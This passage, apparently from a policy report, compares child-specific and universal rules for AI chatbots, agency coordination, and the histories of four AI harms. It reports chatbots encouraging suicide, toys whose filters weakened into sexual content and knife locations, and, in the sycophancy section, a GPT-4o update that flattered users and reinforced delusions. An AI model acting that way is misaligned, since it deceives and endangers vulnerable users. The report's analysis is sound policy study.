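When the danger is rare, even a good detector raises many false alarms. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 1,500 of them are in danger, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 per cent. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them finds 1,350 and misses 150. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it adds nearly 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in eight is correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would make more than half of the flags correct. These accuracy rates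 are invented for illustration.

Whether that many false alarms are tolerable depends on the response they trigger. Showing a crisis line's number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. Calling the police or a relative could do lasting damage, and people who heard about it might stop confiding in the chatbot. Detection is therefore a reasonable trigger for mild responses to acute danger, but a poor basis for restricting what an adult may do.

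### How many chatbot users are children?

Because detection is unreliable for slow harms, legislators must still choose between protecting a group and protecting everyone. The choice depends partly on how many of those exposed belong to the group. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports that Ofcom's November 2026 survey in Britain covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. Among the children who use the internet, 81 per cent had used a chatbot in the past six months. The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026) reports that 64 per cent of the 2,081 adults surveyed had used one recently.

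Children are more likely than adults to use chatbots, but the UK has roughly 8 million people aged 8 to 17 compared with 54 million adults. If the survey's rates hold across the country, about 6.5 million children and 35 million adults use chatbots, which would make children about 16 per cent of users.

Adults probably also outnumber children among people who turn to a chatbot for emotional reasons. Nine per cent of the child users wanted company or someone to talk to, which would be about 600,000 children. Eight per cent of adults, or possibly only of adult users, had used a chatbot for mental health, which would be at least about 2.8 million people. The comparison is rough because the two questions were different.

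Roleplay is more common among teenagers than adults. Just over a third of those aged 13 to 17 had taken part in it, while 12 per cent of adults had talked to AI characters, but the survey questions differed.

Emotional use of AI continues after 18, when the protections for children end. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) surveyed people aged 18 to 24 in Britain and found that four in five had interacted with an AI companion and two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles* found that 12 per cent of adult AI users used it for conversation, rising to 19 per cent of those aged 25 to 34. Autonomy's figures are much higher and may rest on a broader definition of a companion.

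Children's use also varies. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3 per cent of adolescents surveyed in England had used AI for mental health support, with markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable young people. An age rule gives all these young people the same protection. These surveys show who uses chatbots, but not who is harmed by them.

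### Would a rule for children prevent more harm than a rule for everyone?

A simple calculation can combine exposure with risk. Let *g* be the group's share of users, and let *r* be how many times likelier a member is to suffer harm than anyone else. The group's share of all harm is then

*gr* / (*gr* + 1 − *g*)

Suppose, for illustration, that children are 15 per cent of users, close to the British estimate, and face three times the risk that adults do. Children would then suffer about 35 per cent of the harm (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.85)), and adults would suffer the other 65 per cent despite their lower individual risk.

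Suppose that children bear 35 per cent of all harm, that age checks identify 80 per cent of them, and that the rule halves the harm those identified children suffer. Total harm falls by 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 14 per cent. A universal safeguard that cut everyone's harm by 20 per cent would do better, even though it would help each protected child less. The rule for children would prevent more harm only if children bore over half of the total, which would require their risk to be more than about 5.7 times that of adults.

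| Children's risk compared with adults' | Children's share of all harm | Harm prevented by the rule for children | Harm prevented by the universal safeguard | Harm prevented by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8% | 3% | 20% | 23% |
| The same | 15% | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| 3 times | 35% | 14% | 20% | 31% |
| 5.7 times | 50% | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| 10 times | 64% | 26% | 20% | 40% |

The last column assumes that the rule for children works equally well on whatever harm the universal safeguard leaves.

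The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the same pattern in disease in 1985. Women over 40 run a much higher risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but younger women have so many more babies that mothers under 30 accounted for about half the cases.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the universal safeguard prevented only 10 per cent of harm, the rule for children would do better once their risk was about 1.9 times that of adults. If age checks caught only half of the children, their risk would have to be about 23 times that of adults for the rule to match a universal safeguard that prevented 20 per cent of harm. The assumption that harm would be halved is also optimistic, since British children reported about as much harmful content after the Online Safety Act's duties began as before.

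Legislators may also reasonably care more about harm to a child than about the same harm to an adult. Counting each child's harm twice has the same effect as doubling *r*, so a threefold risk would count as sixfold and the rule for children would come out slightly ahead. Whether to give children's harm this extra weight is a moral judgement that a survey can't settle.

The calculation leaves out the drawbacks of the universal option. Xu and colleagues warn that refusing every sensitive topic, or making every chatbot cold, would take support away from isolated people and send some of them to less regulated systems. A universal safeguard is more attractive when it prevents a specific danger without restricting ordinary conversation.

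There seems to be no reliable estimate of *r* for chatbots, and it probably differs by harm. Suicide rates in England and Wales are highest among people in their forties and fifties and much lower among children. If harm from chatbots follows the same pattern, an age rule aimed at suicide would miss most of the deaths, and California is right to apply its suicide protocol to users of every age. Simulated romance may be different. Teenagers seem more drawn to roleplay and have less experience to compare it with, so the case for an age trigger is much better there.

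## Where does coordination between agencies fail under each approach?

A well-chosen trigger does not settle which agency will act, because most products and frauds concern several agencies at once. Coordination between them can fail in three ways. A gap occurs when no agency acts on a harm, as with talking AI toys. An overlap occurs when several agencies act on the same harm separately, at extra cost, as with scams in the United States. A conflict occurs when one agency's rules make it harder for a company to follow another's, as with age checks under Britain's online safety and privacy laws.

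### Thirteen agencies against scams

In the US, protecting older people from fraud is split among agencies that deal with fraud against anyone, and no single agency is in charge. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 13 of these agencies. GAO's *Consumer Protection* (2025) reports that none of the 13 knew of a government-wide strategy against scams. The government also had no common definition of a scam and no common count of victims or losses.

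Bagdoyan (2026), in *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*, told Congress on GAO's behalf that the 13 agencies mostly work independently. All of them try to prevent scams, for example by publishing consumer alerts. About half collect information, and most investigate or respond. They sometimes cooperate. The FTC, for instance, runs a complaints database that takes reports from 46 contributors, including the FBI, and law enforcement agencies can search it. But the agencies don't all record the same details, such as the type of scam or the method of payment, so nobody can calculate an exact total.

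The estimated size of the problem therefore depends on which agency gives the figure. The FBI estimated that it received about 589,400 scam complaints in 2023, with losses of $10.55 billion. The FTC put that year's consumer fraud losses at $158.3 billion, 15 times as much, mainly because it allowed for victims who never report. The Treasury, working from banking data filed in 2021, estimated $200 billion in suspicious activity linked to impersonation alone. These figures measure different things and don't contradict each other, but a legislator choosing between payment holds and stricter phone rules can't tell from them which would save more money.

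In April 2025 GAO made 16 recommendations on scams, divided among the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Its summer 2026 updates still listed all 16 as open. The CFPB is waiting to see what the FBI and the FTC do. The FBI paused work on the national strategy GAO asked it to lead so that it could respond to a March 2026 executive order on cybercrime and fraud. It is also waiting for new legislation before it helps define a scam. The FTC objects that the definition GAO suggested, which the Federal Reserve wrote, doesn't match its own legal duties. The FBI thinks agencies like the FTC are better placed to produce a national estimate, and the FTC replies that it already publishes estimates.

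Each of these positions is defensible, but together they mean that nobody produces the count. Overlap can create such gaps because, when several agencies are equally responsible for a task, each can easily leave it to the others.

In 2022 Congress required a coordinating group for older people, and the FTC set one up with four committees, on consumer education, industry training, detection technology and research into prevention messages. None covered common data or joint enforcement. Bagdoyan also notes that although some agencies assign extra staff to older victims, they resolve those cases through the same process as anyone else's. So the federal government has coordinated much of its advice to older people, but not how it counts their losses or pursues the criminals.

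### Who checks what a toy says?

Several companies now sell stuffed animals and dolls that run on chatbots. Such a toy is a physical product, a device that records children and a source of conversation, and American law deals with each of these separately.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates toys. In January 2026, three senators wrote to ask it to protect children from the risks of AI products (Office of Senator Klobuchar, *Klobuchar, Cantwell, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*). The next month, the CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, told a toy industry fair that the agency is "not a content regulator" (Feldman, 2026, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*). He said that it deals with physical injury and has neither the authority nor the expertise to judge mental, emotional or psychological harm, and that going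 further would risk exceeding the limits Congress had set.

Feldman named the children's privacy law COPPA as one of the frameworks that already apply to chatbot toys. The FTC enforces COPPA, but it covers the information a toy collects, not the answers it gives. In March, a letter from senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) urged the FTC to investigate whether makers of AI toys were engaging in deceptive practices, and raised concerns about the security of children's data.

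| What could go wrong | US agency | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| A battery overheats or a small part comes off | CPSC | Product safety law and the mandatory toy standard |
| The toy stores a child's voice without a parent's consent | FTC | COPPA |
| The maker advertises educational benefits it can't support | FTC | Ban on deceptive practices |
| The toy talks to a child about sex | None with a clear duty | The FTC might act if the maker had promised safe conversations |
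| A child gets hurt by following the toy's instructions | Unclear | The CPSC excludes injuries that the product's physical characteristics or operation did not directly cause |

Toys have already failed in the ways the last two rows describe. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 safety report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), two of them gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. One, a $120 stuffed panda, listed ten places to find knives in a house and explained how to light a match. The researchers were looking for failures, so the tests don't show how often a child would hear such things.

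If a child burned her hand after the panda's lesson on matches, the CPSC might still decide it had no case. A lawyer could argue that talking is how the panda operates, but Feldman's speech suggests the agency would resist this.

Retailers have filled part of the gap. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys that PIRG had flagged (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). Amazon now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys and to meet extra safety and privacy requirements, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026). Retailers can take these steps without a statute, but the steps don't stop manufacturers from selling through their own websites.

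States may fill more of the gap. New York's new law on companion chatbots covers generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, which could include talking toys. California will pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January, according to the blog post *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (toynews-online.biz, 2026), the only source for this date.

The CPSC already enforces a toy standard written to protect children, but it lacks power over a certain kind of harm. A new rule for children would not help if Congress gave it to the CPSC without extending the agency's power to that harm.

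### Age checks against data minimisation

Under UK data protection law, an organisation should collect no more personal information than it needs, a principle called data minimisation. But under the Online Safety Act, a service that allows pornography must know which of its users are adults, and every way of checking involves personal information. Ofcom enforces the Act and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, so a company could fear that satisfying one regulator would lead to a fine from the other.

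The two regulators answered this in March 2026 with Ofcom and the ICO's *Age Assurance* (2026), a joint statement for online services. They reconcile the duties mainly by separating the decision to check ages from the handling of the data:

- Where the Act requires a check, that legal obligation gives the company its lawful basis for using the information.
- The company may collect only what is strictly necessary to confirm an age or age range.
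- It must tell users what it collects, why, and for how long it keeps the information.
- Users must be able to challenge a wrong result.

The regulators also agree that asking users to state their age is not enough by itself. They don't expect companies to use methods that are technically infeasible or whose risks to people's rights outweigh the benefits.

Ofcom and the ICO give the example of a large social media service with a minimum age of 13 and a section for adult material. Anyone who wants to see the adult section must pass a highly effective age check, whether or not they have an account. The service also checks age when someone opens an account, to keep out children under 13, so a 30-year-old might face two checks.

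Privacy law is part of the reason for the check at sign-up. The Online Safety Act does not require the service to enforce its minimum age with strong checks, although Ofcom recommends them for the services children use most. A service without strong checks must assume that younger children are present and protect them. Under data protection law, however, a company generally has no lawful basis for using the data of a child below its own minimum age, so the ICO expects an effective barrier. Inside Privacy's *Ofcom and ICO Issue Joint Statement on Age Assurance* reports that the ICO has sent platforms an open letter urging them to strengthen their age checks. This narrows the conflict, at least for children, but most of the privacy burden still falls on adults.

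The statement still leaves companies to make the hard judgement of how much certainty about age is proportionate to the risk. Neither of its two worked examples is a chatbot, and a chatbot company may also hold months of private conversation.

An unresolved conflict can lead a court to strike down a law. France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for under-15s because of how the law treated privacy in the age checks the ban would have required, Inside Privacy reports.

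### Fifty states and Congress

The United States also has coordination problems between levels of government. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026 and warned that a patchwork of state laws would make compliance harder without doing much for children. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) gives a wider count of 464 bills since 2025, from 49 states and the District of Columbia, including bills on AI in areas such as health care. These counts overstate the problem because companies have to follow only the bills that become law. By July, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law.

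Even a few laws can interact badly. A company that wants to run one product in both New York and California will probably follow New York's stricter limit on using a minor's old health information. Children in California could then lose the exception their state makes for information needed to protect them.

Capability-based laws have the same problem on a smaller scale. From January 2027 a developer may have to report one critical safety incident to New York, California and the EU, each with its own deadline. Most of this is duplicated paperwork, though a second office might notice something the first missed.

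Congress could end the duplication through preemption, by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), citing an Axios story, reports that the White House was negotiating a trade with senators in June 2026. The package would block state regulation of AI for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Senator Marsha Blackburn led the drafting, and free speech groups objected.

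This would have replaced one kind of oversight with another. If the block covered every state AI law, it would suspend California's and New York's frontier model acts, and nothing in the three federal measures would replace them. It might also suspend state chatbot laws for children, even though the Kids Online Safety Act was designed for social media. The GUARD Act, a bill aimed at chatbots and minors, was still waiting for a full Senate vote in June, according to PYMNTS.

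A Senate draft that emerged in September would be a more even exchange. It would also override state AI laws, but it would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Later that month, News From The States judged Congress unlikely to take significant action on AI before the November elections (*‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so any wider deal will probably have to suit a different Congress.

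### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their general consumer protection laws rather than waiting for AI laws (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a separate case in their own courts.

Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona says the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, that teenagers use it for an average of under 15 minutes a day, and that it wants policies for the whole industry and "not just one company".

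General consumer law avoids most of the boundaries described in this section. Iowa's case covers children, adults and medical advice together, whereas a federal response might need the FDA for the medical advice and the FTC for the rest. The same law could protect both the 40-year-old man and the 14-year-old girl. But it mostly works after the harm has happened, and each state must persuade its own court that the company deceived or mistreated consumers, so eight courts could reach different results.

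States can coordinate well without a shared agency. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes an activist who called the October cases the most significant coordinated state action against an AI company so far. In August, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement that resolved claims by nearly every state and added child safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The settlement bound only Meta, but it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, presumably to avoid bearing the cost alone. A similar outcome against OpenAI could spread to other chatbot companies.

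### Would an agency for each group remove these boundaries?

Haldane's committee and Gulick both expected agencies for groups of people to conflict with agencies for services. The three cases suggest that an agency for a group of people would remove some boundaries between agencies and create others, and that the larger effect depends on the harm.

AI toys are the best case for a children's agency. An agency covering every harm to a child could not treat a toy panda's advice about knives as another agency's responsibility. It would still have to share oversight of the toy's battery with the CPSC and of its recordings with the FTC, unless Congress transferred those powers. If Congress did, the children's agency would need its own engineers and data specialists, and the CPSC would still need engineers for other products.

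An agency for older people would probably make coordination on scams worse. If one call centre defrauded a 59-year-old and a 61-year-old, two agencies would be chasing the same criminals. A 2024 Justice Department study found that people aged 60 and over experienced fraud at the same rate as younger people. The new agency would also be the fourteenth dealing with scams, unless Congress closed or merged some of the others.

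Age checks affect both a child's safety and their privacy. A children's agency could decide internally how to balance the two, which would give companies one answer sooner. But Ofcom has reason to defend safety and the ICO privacy, and they had to publish how they reconciled the two. A children's agency could compromise without explaining its decision, and it would have little reason to defend adults' privacy, which the checks also affect.

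A population agency therefore replaces boundaries between kinds of harm with boundaries between groups of people. This helps when the harm falls mostly on one group, as with toys, but hurts when the same offender or product harms everyone.

### Do coordinating bodies work?

Britain has tried to coordinate its regulators without merging them. The competition authority, the ICO and Ofcom formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. Members plan joint work through the forum but keep their separate duties, and it has no legal powers over them or over companies. In 2024 it opened a pilot advice service that let a company put one question about AI and digital products to several regulators and get a joint informal answer.

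Most of the evidence that the forum works is a record of what its members have produced. Ofcom and the ICO had published joint statements in 2022 and 2024, before the one on age assurance, so they were already used to cooperating. There seems to be no published measurement of whether the forum has improved companies' compliance or users' safety. The medicines regulator was not among the forum's four members, so a chatbot that gives medical advice to teenagers would raise questions that the forum couldn't answer alone.

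Regulators coordinated late on age checks. The Online Safety Act's duties to protect children began in July 2025, and the regulators' joint statement followed eight months later, after online services had carried out tens of millions of checks. Each regulator had already published guidance, which the joint statement mostly summarises, but a single explanation would have been more useful before companies chose their systems.

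Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre offers stronger evidence because losses were measured. Bagdoyan cites it as an example of a government-wide approach and reports that losses fell 13.1 per cent from 2022 to 2023, a decline the Australian government attributes to the centre. The centre opened only in July 2023, so it can't explain the whole decline. The larger fall in 2024 is better evidence, though the centre may not explain all of that either.

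Unlike the British forum, the Australian centre sits inside one regulator, the competition and consumer commission, and has a specific harm to reduce. The United States could not easily judge whether a similar centre worked, because it has no common count of losses to compare before and after.

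## Which approach notices new harms first?

Four AI harms have histories long enough to show who noticed them and how long officials then took to respond. They are emotional dependence on companion chatbots, AI-made sexual images, chatbots that flatter adults and reinforce their delusions, and AI models' ability to hack computer systems.

### How to date a harm

Each history needs three dates:

- the first warning, meaning the earliest published statement that AI the public could already use was causing the harm, or could cause it;
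- the first official act, meaning the first time a public body did something about it, such as testing for it, ordering a company to stop or passing a law;
- the first binding rule, meaning the first legal requirement in force that covers it.

General predictions don't count as noticing a harm first. If they did, the credit for chatbot harms would go to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the ELIZA program in the 1960s and wrote in 1976 that brief contact with it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

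The kind of body behind each date matters as much as the date, because noticing a harm is different from acting on it. A regulator can act quickly on someone else's warning, while a researcher who spots a harm early may have no power to stop it. The dates are also provisional, because an obscure paper or a small agency may have come earlier.

### Emotional dependence on companion chatbots

The start-up Luka launched the companion app Replika in 2017, and it had more than 10 million users by 2022. In January 2022 Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina published a pilot study warning that users could come to depend on it. In December 2022 Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues published *Too human and not human enough*, an analysis of 582 posts about mental health that Replika users had written on Reddit. Harmful experiences appeared in 218 posts and helpful ones in 144. Some users believed that the chatbot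 had feelings and needs, and kept attending to it even when it made them feel worse. Others became distressed when Luka changed its features.

The researchers found these posts by searching for words such as "depression" and "suicidal", so the sample is weak evidence of how common the harm was. But the posts show how the harm works, and that explanation doesn't depend on the user being a child.

The first official action came in February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority stopped Replika from using Italians' personal data, citing risks to minors and "emotionally fragile people" (Pollina and Coulter, 2023, *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*). The authority didn't need a chatbot law because data protection law covers every industry. Luka, Replika's developer, had said that minors could not use the chatbot but had no way of checking users' ages. In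 April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million and found that its newer age checks were still deficient.

The first death to attract wide attention was an adult's. In March 2023 the widow of a Belgian man in his thirties said that he had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. According to the OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), the chatbot reportedly encouraged suicidal thoughts linked to his fears about climate change. Belga's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reported that Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation called the case "a grave precedent".

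No capability rule now in force would have covered Eliza, which ran on GPT-J, a free model with about 6 billion parameters trained on roughly 400 billion tokens (fragments of words). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training GPT-J took about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/7,000 of California's threshold for a frontier model.

A 14-year-old boy in Florida who had used Character.AI died in February 2024, and his mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death.

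Child-safety bodies mostly issued warnings later. Australia's eSafety office published an advisory on companion chatbots in February 2025, and in April the American charity Common Sense Media said that nobody under 18 should use them. Both came about two years after the Italian order.

In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure and limit their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for such a study, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025).

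The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so they did not require any company to change its product. The FTC asked how companies make money from user engagement, approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. These were good questions, because companies hold most of this evidence and outside researchers had been relying on Reddit. But the inquiry focused on young people, although neither the earliest research nor the Belgian death was specific to them.

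A New York law that took effect in November 2025 seems to be the first binding rule written for companion chatbots. It requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both laws apply these duties to users of all ages, but neither prohibits companies from encouraging dependence. From July 2027, SB 1119 will require companies to take reasonable measures against this, but only for children.

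### The gap in the Online Safety Act

The British Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, seven months after the Belgian case became public, but the Act did not cover chatbots that talk to one person at a time. Ofcom, the regulator, first tried to explain how the existing law applied. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* connects Ofcom's open letter of November 2024 to the American teenager's death and to chatbots that imitated two dead British girls.

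The letter did not satisfy campaigners. In April 2025 Andy Burrows, who runs the suicide prevention charity the Molly Rose Foundation, called Ofcom's response "muddled and confused". He complained that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger even the Act's duties on illegal content, according to The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025).

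In December 2025 Ofcom confirmed that the Act does not cover some standalone chatbots and said that any change was up to government and Parliament.

A scandal over a different issue prompted ministers to act. In early 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexual images of real people. The government then announced that it would seek powers to bring chatbots clearly within the Act (Rei-Anderson, 2026, *Grokking the Online Safety Act*). On 2 March, two ministers conceded that the Act applied unevenly to generative AI and proposed an amendment (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). The amendment became law in the Crime and Policing Act at the end of April.

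The amendment lets ministers extend the Act to other AI services by regulation and give Ofcom powers over them similar to its existing ones. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), Stephenson Harwood expects ministers to use the amendment together with powers in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which passed the same week. By early December, ministers had made no regulations on chatbots.

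The new power does not close the whole gap, because it covers only illegal content and the use of AI to commit serious offences. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so regulations could cover a chatbot that did so, as Eliza reportedly did. But making a widow dependent on a chatbot is not a crime, so the power would not help her. Ofcom is still studying that harm. Its discussion paper on how AI companions could affect online safety, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), came out in late November, nearly five years after the first academic warning.

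### AI-made sexual images

A journalist was the first to notice the harm of deepfake pornography. In December 2017 Samantha Cole of the technology site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was using freely available AI tools to put famous women's faces into pornographic videos. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96 per cent of them as non-consensual pornography.

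Some laws covered deepfakes before the technology appeared. In August 2017 New South Wales made it a crime to share an intimate image of someone without consent, including an image altered to appear to show their private parts. The law's drafters had ordinary photo editing in mind, but their wording also covers deepfakes. Virginia, among the first places to legislate after Cole's report, extended its law on sharing sexual images to faked ones in July 2019.

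These laws punish the people who share images. For years hardly any law restricted the companies that supplied the tools, although DeepNude, an app that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, had appeared in 2019.

Child-protection bodies documented one part of the problem. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported that users had posted more than 20,000 AI-made images to a single dark web forum in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal.

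The EU added its ban on AI "nudifier" tools to a bill intended mainly to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. The European Commission proposed that bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. Images made with Grok then caused outrage, which Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) connects to the ban. In March, members of the European Parliament wanted to add a ban, according to Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on one on 7 May, as the Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

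The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that it covers three kinds of conduct:

- selling or supplying an AI system made to create non-consensual sexual images or images of child sexual abuse;
- supplying one without reasonable safety measures to prevent users from creating them;
- using an AI system to create them.

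The rule on safety measures matters most for general-purpose products like Grok, whose makers can truthfully say they built them for other purposes. Companies that break the AI Act's prohibitions face its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The act's definition of a "deployer" leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a teenager who makes a fake picture of a classmate at home is a matter for national criminal law.

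The ban is a universal safeguard that applies regardless of the age of the person in the picture or the amount of computation used to build the model. Michael McNamara, one of the members of Parliament who steered the amendment, said in Parliament's *AI Act* press release that the apps overwhelmingly affect women. A rule protecting only children would therefore have excluded most of the people affected.

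Britain acted against the tools at about the same time. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) describes new offences in the Crime and Policing Act aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse images. The Act also gives platforms 48 hours to take down intimate images.

### Chatbots that flatter adults

In late 2022 researchers at Anthropic measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and found that larger models did it more. They were not studying mental illness. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard made that connection in August 2023, when he warned in a journal editorial that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. That year a British court heard how a Replika chatbot had encouraged a 19-year-old man who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 planning to kill the Queen. The judge found that he had become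 psychotic.

The danger became widely known through a mistake at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained in early May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often give good ratings to replies that agree with them. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

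The problem continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. In May 2025 a 47-year-old Canadian spent about 300 hours over three weeks with ChatGPT, which assured him that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula. That October OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have been ill without a chatbot, so the figure measures how many such people were exposed to ChatGPT rather than how many it harmed.

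The first official act aimed at this harm seems to be a December 2025 letter in which dozens of American state attorneys general told AI companies to address "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Binding rules are still scarce. China's ban on flattering users into emotional dependence has applied to adults since July 2026, but it covers only products that keep up an emotional relationship and doesn't mention delusions. Levy reported that New York's ban on flattery protects only users under 18.

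Rules for children missed the problem because most of the reported cases involved adults. Schizophrenia typically begins between the late teens and the early thirties, so an age rule stops protecting people around when their risk rises. A list of vulnerable groups that included psychiatric patients would have helped little more, because people in a first episode usually have no diagnosis. Xu and colleagues add that the harm comes from many small affirmations that make a delusion more coherent, and no single reply need look dangerous.

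Capability thresholds missed it for a different reason. The update made GPT-4o more agreeable without making it much more capable, and the amount of computation used in training doesn't show whether a model is agreeable or honest. California's frontier act was not yet in force, and it would have required OpenAI to assess only catastrophic risks. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework ten days before the update.

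OpenAI could have caught ChatGPT's sycophancy by testing for it before release, since researchers had been measuring sycophancy for more than two years. But the company lacked a reason to treat a bad result as a danger. A sector regulator might have supplied one, because medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries, but ChatGPT was not a medical device.

### Models' hacking ability

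Hacking is the only one of the four harms that people measured before it did much damage. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that outside testers had found the model could explain some software flaws but was poor at exploiting them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023 with tests that it makes harder as models improve, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In November 2025, more than two years after GPT-4's release, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations.

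On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The company's own tests had shown a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a limited group of companies to use in securing their software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had already marked a notable jump in February. AISI found Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks.

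An AI company has some interest in describing its product as dangerously powerful, as sceptics pointed out. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports their view, but one of its sources said that Mythos found more flaws with less detailed instructions, so users needed less skill.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) gives the best outside estimate of Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploiting known flaws, into one index. In April, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models equal because they used results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks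 on which both models were close to the maximum score.

The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, heavily audited software that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this work probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

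The tests identified a real jump, and Anthropic voluntarily acted on them before general release. Probably nobody could have forced it to, because California's act does not let officials block a model and the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August. A competitor with the same results could have sold its model to everyone.

### Comparing the four histories

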